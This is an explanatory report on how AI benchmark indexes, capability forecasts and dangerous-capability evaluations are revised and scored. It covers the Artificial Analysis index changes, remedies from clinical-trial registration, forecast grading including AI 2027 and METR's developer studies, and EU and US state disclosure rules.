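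To explain the timing, the firm said it had been building version 5 for months and brought some of its changes forward because models were improving so fast. It said it had also "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through recent launches. It wanted more realistic tasks and more private test sets, and maintained that each change "stands on its own merits".

Critics online replied that the update gave OpenAI a boost just after its new model had disappointed, and would have looked better if it had come before the two launches. They also complained more generally that people seldom make such adjustments unless a result looks wrong. One defender answered that the old index was clearly bad because Astra was much better than Sol. That belief is a reason to investigate the index, but if people also use it to choose the changes, the index can no longer provide independent evidence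 that Astra is better.

The published scores allow a partial check. Astra beats Sol on all four benchmarks that the two updates added, but a better model would beat its predecessor on most new tests anyway. Astra leads by 19.2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a 10% weight, so that test accounts for about 1.9 points of its six-point lead on the index. About 2.5 more points come from AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge and the tendency to make up answers. That test had been in the index since January, so Astra's improvement on it doesn't come from new tests, though the updates slightly raised its weight.

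The weights are harder to defend on evidence alone. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, which rates models through head-to-head comparisons on professional tasks. Version 4.2 cut the combined weight of that test and the banking test from 34% to 15%. But AA-Briefcase received the largest weight of any new test, 15%, and Fable 5.1 beats Astra on it, so someone trying to help OpenAI could have chosen more favorable weights.

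Artificial Analysis did not publish the effect of each change, or the old and new totals side by side, though it could have done so while it still had fresh results on both versions. The announcement on its website also leaves out some details. The change of harness for Terminal-Bench appears in the company's post on X, and a change to how GDP.pdf handles images appears only in the version history on its methodology page.

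The firm's article on Astra makes the sequence even harder to follow. It is now dated September 9 and reports that Astra "ties leadership" with Fable 5.1 on both the Intelligence Index and a separate index of coding agents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm probably rewrote the original article, because a passage on prices matches the earlier text in OODA Loop almost word for word. In that earlier text, Astra also trailed Fable 5.1 on the coding index, by 67 to 70. The September article gives both models a score of 62 on that index, which the firm had also updated, and doesn't mention the earlier results.

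Version 5 came out on October 28. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as the biggest redesign since January, with 60% of the weight on private tests or answers. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. The firm removed GDPval-AA and halved the weight of GDP.pdf, which it had introduced less than two months before. Astra's score rose back to 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Astra has now scored 61, 55, 53 and 57 within about two months.

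Version 5 also left out most older models. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of 87 matching models on November 2, and now stores each version's scores separately. For this reason, Globaia, which had used the index to chart progress since 2023, switched to Epoch AI's capabilities index. Artificial Analysis has launched a separate Progress Index for long-run comparisons, which it describes as a single scale that stays consistent over time. The Progress Index estimates a model's ability from its pattern of results across tests, so the models don't all have to be run on the same tests.

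### Is the timing evidence?

A sound change is arguably sound whenever someone makes it. Before version 4.2, the index gave programs in one benchmark 60 seconds to run and failed correct ones that took longer. The firm raised the limit to 300 seconds. Failing a correct program was as much a mistake in August as it would have been in December, and an evaluator who kept the old limit because the timing of a change looked bad would knowingly publish wrong scores.

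The opposing argument is that timing matters because readers see only the changes an evaluator made, not the others it could have made. Suppose ten changes are defensible, and five would help a certain model while five would hurt it. An evaluator who makes only the five that help can honestly defend each one and still produce a misleading ranking. The timing is then evidence of how the evaluator chose the changes, which readers can't learn by examining each change on its own.

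Both arguments seem right to me as far as they go, and which matters more depends on the type of change. A correction has a right answer that outsiders can check, and once they have checked it, they learn little more from its date, though the timing may still suggest that errors in the other direction remain. Index weights can't be checked this way, because there is no right answer to whether office work should count for 30% or 34% of an intelligence index. Readers have to trust the procedure that produced the number, and the timing is one of the few things they know about that procedure.

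The timing in this case is fairly weak evidence of favoritism. Launches were so frequent in 2026 that almost any update would have followed one. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) marked six new entries on its chart from the previous eight days. The new tests weren't built in response to the result either, since the papers on AutomationBench and GDP.pdf date from April and July. But the firm had no public procedure that would have produced the same update if Astra had come first at launch. Without one, even a firm with good motives can't demonstrate that the result had no influence.

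### Fixing decisions in advance

The most direct remedy is an analysis plan, a dated document in which the evaluator states the tasks, settings, scoring rule and choice of headline figure before testing the model. The plan should also cover how to handle foreseeable problems, such as crashed runs or cheating. For example, METR's standard rule for cheating gave it a reason to favor one of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

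A plan can't anticipate every bug, and it makes no sense to follow a plan that turns out to be wrong. The evaluator can depart from it, provided they disclose the change and keep the result under the original plan available. A vague plan offers little protection against changes chosen to get a better result. For example, "we will exclude faulty tasks" permits almost any exclusion. A much stricter rule would be "we will exclude a task if two reviewers who haven't seen the scores agree that its answer key is wrong."

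Psychology offers some evidence that fixing a plan in advance changes results. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the researchers collect data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of 71 registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses, so the plans may not explain the whole 52-point gap, but they could still explain much of it.

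### A calendar for updates

The evaluator can announce an index's update dates in advance, so that no single result can trigger a change. Official statisticians do this; the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, revises the weights in its consumer price index every January. Artificial Analysis has not updated its index on a regular schedule. Its version history shows one version that lasted a single day in August 2025, another that lasted five months, and at least four versions in September 2026.

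If evaluators update an index only on scheduled dates, known errors stay in the scores until the next update. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by correcting errors immediately and saving new tests and weights for the scheduled update. Developers might then time their launches around the schedule, but that seems a smaller problem than changing the index in response to launches.

Changes can also be triggered by results rather than dates. datamager, a blogger who re-analysed the index's data, proposes rules under which at least three tests must be too hard for the best models, no test may carry more than 40% of the measurement, and any test likely to saturate within six months must be removed. CORE-Bench's 80% threshold for opening its private test set was a simple rule of this kind. Such rules respond to results, as they should, but apply no matter whose result it is. Somebody still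 has to choose the replacement test, which a rule about when to change an index doesn't settle.

### Equal scrutiny and hidden rankings

Equal scrutiny means that good results get the same checks as bad ones. In the example of 100 models, the evaluator made 25 checks, all on disappointing scores. If it had chosen the 25 scores at random, it would have found only about 12 or 13 faults, roughly half in each direction. About 37 scores would still be wrong instead of 25, but the average error would be zero again. An evaluator who mainly wants the individual scores to be right might accept the bias, while one who wants to know how fast models are improving should prefer the random checks. If the budget allows, running a fixed set of log checks on every new model is better than either approach, because it avoids this trade-off.

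The last remedy is to make decisions without seeing which models they help. *Blind analysis* (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015) describes how physicists do this by adding a secret offset to their data or scrambling the labels. They remove the offset or restore the labels only after they have settled the analysis. An index publisher could select tests and weights using only models that are at least three months old, then freeze the method before running the newest ones. It could also have staff judge disputed tasks from transcripts with the model names removed.

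Blinding can fail because people who work with models every day may recognise a model's style. It also can't help once the result is public, as Astra's was on September 3. But an evaluator can still choose a criterion that doesn't involve the ranking, as Artificial Analysis did in August when it selected a grader by its agreement with people.

### What happened when medicine tried disclosure

Clinical trials are the best place to see whether disclosure rules work, because for years researchers have had to name their outcomes in advance. A trial of a heart drug might name deaths within a year as its primary outcome, the one used to judge whether the drug works. If deaths don't fall but hospital visits do, the researchers may be tempted to report hospital visits as the main result instead. Making that change is called outcome switching, and anyone can detect it by comparing the trial's public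 registration with the published paper.

In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan and colleagues compared 102 trial protocols from Danish ethics committees with the published reports, before trial registration was common. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. When asked about unreported outcomes, 86% of the trial researchers who replied denied having any, despite evidence to the contrary.

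Registration made such changes easier to spot but didn't end them. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials, of which only 147 were adequately registered. Of those 147, 46 (31%) had a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. Of the 23 discrepancies whose direction could be judged, 19 favored a statistically significant result. One would expect this pattern if the results influenced the changes.

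The COMPare project also tried to get the record corrected. Over six weeks in 2015, Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed guidelines requiring authors to declare changed outcomes. *COMPare* (2019) covers 67 trials. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them. The team sent correction letters about 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and two journals published none.

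Editors at one of the journals objected that registry entries can be out of date and that COMPare had counted some legitimate differences as misreporting. That is a fair reason not to treat every discrepancy as bias, but it doesn't explain why authors left so many changes undeclared. The problem persisted in later research. A 2023 review by the TARG Meta-Research Group, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, combined 89 studies, mostly of clinical trials, and estimated that the share of papers with a changed primary outcome would typically be between 10% and 68%, depending on the sample.

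Advance registration may still have done a lot of good. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large heart trials funded by one US institute. Before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) afterwards. This comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, because medicine changed in other ways over that period, and better standard care may have left less room for new treatments to help.

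Asking AI evaluators to disclose changes isn't enough if nobody compares the final report with the plan, or if nothing happens when the two differ. COMPare could make that comparison only because dated registrations existed. Artificial Analysis keeps a public history of its versions, which is more than many evaluators do, but it records decisions after the firm has made them, so readers can't tell from it what the firm would have done if the scores had been different.

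The analogy with clinical trials is weaker for an index that runs for years. A trial has one question and then ends, but an index has to change as models improve, so its advance plan must mostly be rules for changing it. AI evaluators can also often re-score old runs and publish both the old and new results, while researchers whose trial never measured hospital visits can't go back and measure them.

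Outsiders can sometimes repeat an AI evaluation, which would be far harder with a large drug trial, but the move to private tests limits this. Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its index from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5. The firm did this to stop developers from gaming the index, which is a good reason, but readers can now check less of the index for themselves and have to rely more on the firm's decisions about how and when to change it.

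## What is owed when a forecast of AI capabilities misses?

When a forecast misses, readers can reasonably expect the forecaster to keep its original wording public, resolve the forecast by its original criteria and publish a score. If the forecaster then issues a new forecast, readers also need to know which assumptions changed and how much each change moved the forecast.

### Scoring a forecast

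The usual measure for a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 20% to an event that then happened scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.04. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. On ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting skill, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) averaged 0.081 and GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

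Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 20% chance, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average, while 0% scores 0.20 and 50% scores 0.25 (lower is better). Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would progress in 2025. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, and the organisers later voided one. The median forecasts on the other three were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so these forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, where lower is better. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every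 time, though three questions about one company are too few to prove much.

For a quantity, the forecaster states a range, such as one with an 80% chance of containing the result, and the scorer records where the result falls. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the figures for the same survey:

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
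|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The average of the last column is about 77%, close to the 80% that well-judged ranges should achieve. A single row is much weaker evidence of how well people set their ranges, because everyone in it was predicting the same outcome. The 58% for revenue means that this one outcome fell outside the ranges of about four people in ten.

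### One miss and a pattern of misses

An 80% range should miss one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence against the method behind it. Ten independent forecasts with such ranges would produce two misses on average and five or more only about 3% of the time, so five misses would be good evidence that the ranges were too narrow. The direction of the errors also matters, because median forecasts should be too low about as often as they are too high. At least nine out of ten would err on the same side only 2% of the time.

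AI forecasts are rarely independent, because one advance can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. OpenAI announced o3 while the 2025 survey was still open, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that the model's reported 24% on FrontierMath already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. Several misses caused by one such advance count for little more than one miss. Misses in the same direction year after year are more damaging, since the forecasters have had time to adjust.

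The Forecasting Research Institute has found some signs of such a pattern. In September 2025 it reported that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks. It then asked a panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems that its makers keep updating. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

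The forecast missed by the question's criteria, but the result is weaker evidence of fast progress than it appears. A commenter on the post noted that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 about one time in twenty. The Forecasting Research Institute also says the question will resolve at 33% or more even if scores on later sets are lower, so chance variation on later sets can raise the final figure but not lower it.

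### A forecast overtaken on a nearly saturated test

*Think Fast*, a 2026 paper, estimated time horizons for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning first. These horizons matter to people who monitor models by reading their reasoning. The paper's median prediction was that the horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, its authors tested GPT-6 Astra and reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* that the model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. They quoted their old forecast at the top of the post, which made the miss easy to see.

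The size of the miss is much less certain, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The unmodified short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far longer than any task in the set. The authors then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. Removing the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9 minutes.

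A reader asked what evidence supported the imaginary failures. The reply was that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would surely fail some tasks that take people days. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many failures to add. Across the 24 combinations tried, the median estimates ran from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

All of those are above 7 minutes, which is decent evidence that Astra passed the first mark early. However, the median across the 16 benchmarks that could each support an estimate is 2 to 3 minutes, which suggests it did not. The post recommends comparing that median with the 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. But the median leaves out the benchmarks that Astra saturated, including some of those where it improved the most.

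The authors also gave Astra a new prompt and took one answer per question instead of eight. They doubt these changes matter, but running GPT-5.5 with the new prompt would have tested that. For now, the accuracy scores are easier to interpret than the horizon. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and it scored an average of 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37.

### Grading AI 2027

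In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. A scenario like this is harder to score than a probability. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. Readers who took it as every author's best guess were mistaken. In January 2026 the group clarified in a post how its forecasts had changed.

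The AI 2027 scenario contained 15 numerical predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores them by pace, where 1 means progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65.

This figure depends on how the group combined the predictions. Averaging by category gives 0.58 to 0.66, while weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative about AI progress. At a pace of 0.65, the events forecast for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, they would run from about May 2027 to mid-2028 at a pace of 0.84. The group disclosed both methods and published a spreadsheet of its gradings, so readers can combine the predictions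 differently.

The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Faulty tasks may explain part of the miss. OpenAI later found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 tasks, and a model that failed all of those could score no more than 83.6%. Epoch AI had doubted that faults were holding scores down, partly because the models it ran had together solved 87% of the problems, though some of those solutions may have come from memory.

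The time horizon prediction has two grades because the group drew the curve wrongly on its original graph. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace implied by a central run of the group's model. The first grade is the fair one for the published forecast, since people saw the graph, while the second helps in deciding whether to keep the model. Publishing only the second would have let the group replace its forecast after seeing the result.

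The grade for AI's effect on the speed of AI research has a different problem, because the AI Futures Project compared its new estimate for early 2026 with its old, unrevised one for April 2025. The estimate for early 2025 was too high, according to a reply from the group, because METR had not yet published its study of developers when the group wrote the scenario. The low grade mostly reflects a changed view of the level, not of the rate of progress, according to a reply quoted on the blog Second Thoughts.

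A hypothetical forecaster believes that AI speeds up research by 20% and predicts that it will speed it up by 40% in a year's time. Better evidence later shows that the true figures were 5% at the start and 25% a year later. The speed-up grew by 20 percentage points, as predicted, but comparing the new 25% with the old 20% makes the growth look like 5 points. To judge the rate of progress, the forecaster has to use revised figures for both dates.

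The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some were worded too vaguely to test. For example, the scenario describes companies "frequently" updating their models. One reader took this to mean retraining every day or week and gave the prediction a lower grade. The prediction that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals was more precise and so easier to mark wrong. The authors now estimate a lead of 0 to 2 months.

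### Separating the causes of a revised forecast

In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists four reasons for the change. The group switched to METR's revised time horizon, TH1.1, and added results from new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

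The update doesn't say how many months each change contributed. A simplified calculation shows how a forecaster could report this. It starts from Opus 4.6's corrected 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, counts a year as 2,000 working hours and assumes a constant doubling time:

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 68 months | 49 months |
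| 1 year | 59 months | 43 months |

Lowering the requirement alone brings the date forward by 9 months, and speeding up the trend alone brings it forward by 19. Together they bring it forward by 25 months rather than 28, because each change has less effect once the other has been made. The group's own model is based on the computing power needed to reach each horizon, so its dates are different, but the group could fill in the same kind of table by changing one input at a time.

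These changes also rest on different kinds of evidence. The doubling time comes largely from measurements, whereas the requirement is a judgment about how long a task AI must handle before it can replace engineers. Opus 4.6 added a data point, supported the faster trend and was the reason for the lower requirement, so if its measured horizon was too high, the error could enter the forecast more than once.

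Lifland's forecast provides a rough check because his median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the update mentions a lower requirement only for Kokotajlo. The new data and faster trend were therefore probably enough on their own to cause a large change. But the two men started from different assumptions, so we can't infer from Lifland's change how far Kokotajlo's median would have moved without the lower requirement. Part of the gap between their forecasts also comes from outside the model, since the AI Futures Project, in a reply to a reader, attributes some of it to a "pure vibes-level difference" about coding agents.

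In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model and reported slightly shorter timelines. Running the new model on the old inputs would separate the effect of the new method from that of new evidence, much as a bridging run does for a benchmark.

Even without such a breakdown, a forecaster can show the old and new numbers together. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from around 15%. Its author warns that these guesses are unstable. If the event happens, the old forecast will have a Brier score of about 0.72 and the new one about 0.49, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores will be about 0.02 and 0.09.

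### METR's study of developers

One of the largest misses on record concerned an experiment on working programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. METR, which ran the study, measured

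S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The developers expected tasks to take 24% less time with AI. Panels of 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 39% and 38% less. In fact, tasks took 19% longer. A job that takes an hour without AI would have taken 46 minutes by the developers' forecast, but took about 71. After the study, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time.

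The experts probably relied on much the same evidence, so their forecasts don't amount to 88 independent errors. Earlier experiments had found that AI saved time, though often on artificial tasks. The developers' predicted times correlated with the actual ones at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer but were wrong about how AI would affect those times.

METR worried that people would read the result as proof that AI tools were useless, especially since its other research showed rapid progress. METR (2025) says it tried to give the most accurate account possible at every length, from one sentence to the full paper. The paper warns that the result may not apply to smaller projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

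METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first. In February 2026 it announced that the data were unreliable and that it would change the design. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers now worked on another task while an AI agent ran, which made their time on each task hard to measure.

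METR (2026) published the raw results anyway. With AI, returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that AI was expected to help most. It calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

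The returning developers' result differs from the 2025 one by 37 points. If the two estimates are independent, this is roughly 2.3 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Better AI tools are a likely cause, but only 10 of the original 16 developers took part, and they may have chosen different tasks. A fairer comparison would recalculate the 2025 result for those 10 alone, which may be possible because METR released both datasets. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a separate analysis, reports that METR's overall estimate from the later data is a speed-up of about 6%. Its own estimate is about 20%, under assumptions chosen to favor AI.

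METR may have caused confusion by reporting "a speedup of -18%", using a minus sign for time saved. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming tools, later said that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", probably because −18% was misread as another slowdown of about the same size. METR would have prevented this by writing "tasks took 18% less time".

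METR is considering several new designs, each with drawbacks. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding some, but would be less realistic than letting them choose their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but recruitment would be harder and the results noisier. None of these designs would produce a number directly comparable with the 19% slowdown. METR also can't easily run the old design alongside a new one, because the old one failed when developers became unwilling to work without AI.

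The original forecasts also remain wrong despite the later result. The developers had predicted a 24% saving on tasks done with the tools of early 2025, and that prediction missed by 43 points, even though it is fairly close to the 18% saving found later.

### Which version of a benchmark should settle a forecast?

Forecasters often predict a score on a benchmark that changes before the question closes. This happened in the 2025 survey with OSWorld, whose maintainers changed most of the tasks that July. Epoch AI also revised the reported result after publication, from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from about 6 points to 13.

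Changing the evaluator can have a similar effect. The survey's starting score for FrontierMath was the 24% OpenAI reported for o3, but the question was resolved using Epoch AI's tests, on which o3's best result was 18.7%. The median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right about the final score, but it implied a gain of 16 points, while the gain on Epoch's tests was 22.

When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, GPT-5.5's reported score on Tier 4 rose from 35.4% to 72.5%. A prediction that the best score would pass 70% that year could have come true because of the correction, without any new model.

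When a math benchmark's answer key is corrected after a forecast is made, the main argument for settling the forecast on the old version is that forecasters based their predictions on its scores. People who extrapolated the trend unknowingly included the effect of the wrong answers, so using the corrected version would penalize them for something unrelated to AI. The argument for the corrected version is that people wanted to predict mathematical ability, which a benchmark with known errors in its answer key doesn't measure properly.

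If the old and corrected versions of a test would resolve a forecasting question differently, the question's wording should determine which one counts. If the question names a version, that version counts. If it asks for the score that the evaluator publishes on a given date, the corrected score counts. If it specifies neither, the old version is the better default, provided someone can still run it, because forecasters knew that test. The organiser can then publish the corrected result next to the official one.

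If the old version is no longer usable and the new one is very different, voiding the question is fairer than estimating a conversion between them. The survey voided a question about whether OpenAI would raise its persuasion risk rating, because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Voiding loses information, so it makes little sense after a minor repair that couldn't have changed the answer.

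However a forecast officially resolves, forecasters should check the benchmark for errors before deciding what they got wrong. The forecaster who wrote Epoch AI's review had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025 and had thought 75% was reasonable. When the result was 40.7%, he said he had misread the difficulty levels and overreacted to o3. Epoch later corrected or removed 128 of the roughly 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If correct answers to all 128 would have been marked wrong, even a perfect model would have scored only about 57% on the original version. His forecast still missed, but his reasoning about the models may have been better than he thought.

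## What do laws and reporting standards require when an evaluation is revised?

Most AI laws and standards cover what developers must report when they release a model, but few have rules for an evaluation that later proves wrong. The clearest exception is the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which requires an update only if the error affects the conclusion about risk.

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A developer reports that its new model scored 57% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skills that could help someone make a biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) uses the same threshold in a sample report, where a higher score would call for further testing. Three months after release, the developer finds mistakes in the answer key. The corrected score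 is 63%, so the developer has lost an important piece of evidence for the model's safety, even though the model hasn't changed.

### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation up to date, including the results of the model's evaluation. There are some exemptions for open-source models. Companies must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but they don't have to publish it.

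According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties took effect for new models on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request.

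Documentation that still lists a score of 57% is arguably out of date once the developer knows the score is 63%, but Article 53 sets no deadline for correcting it and doesn't require the developer to explain the change.

The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keeping their model documentation up to date and retaining earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office could therefore compare the 57% version with the 63% one, even if the public couldn't. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but signing is optional, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

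The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Before releasing one, the developer must write a Model Report for the AI Office explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The chapter's examples of such grounds include serious incidents, changes in the model's capabilities, developments that cast doubt on the external validity of the evaluations, major improvements in evaluation methods, and any other sign that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

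A flawed evaluation can therefore trigger an update only if it affects the safety argument. The correction from 57% to 63% would probably require one, because the developer had relied on the score being below 60%. A correction to 58% would not, nor would a much larger error on a test that played no part in the decision.

The example about better methods can apply even when nobody has made a mistake. If a new harness doubles other models' scores on the same laboratory test, the developer's 57% score may still be accurate for the old harness, but it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill.

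An updated Model Report must include a changelog that explains how and why the developer changed the report, with a version number and date. The developer has a "reasonable" time to finish the update, then five business days to give it to the AI Office. The developer must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, has a separate section for such updates.

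The public may see much less, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries of their Model Reports and updates, and only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Someone who read about the 57% score at launch might never see the changelog.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53*, and took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

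A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results in the report. In the invented case, the model is neither new nor modified, so correcting the score wouldn't require another report.

Changing the threshold might require a disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes an explanation of the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer that responded to the corrected score by raising its threshold from 60% to 65% might therefore have to explain the new threshold publicly, even though it wouldn't have to file a new report about the score.

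SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption would probably protect the original report of 57%, but a developer who repeated that figure after finding the mistake would have a much weaker defence. It is less clear whether leaving the old report online counts as making a false statement.

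A correction could also reach the state but not the public. As Kilpatrick Townsend notes, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, by default every quarter. If the laboratory test were part of such an assessment, the 63% score might appear in the next summary, which state law exempts from public-records requests.

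New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Both laws require large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. The state's attorney general and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will enforce the Act.

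Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it has the same two triggers as California's law. A new or substantially modified model requires a transparency report, and a material change to the framework requires publication and a justification within 30 days. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Wilson Sonsini says the framework and audit provisions start a year later.

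The audit requirement is new among these state laws. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days.

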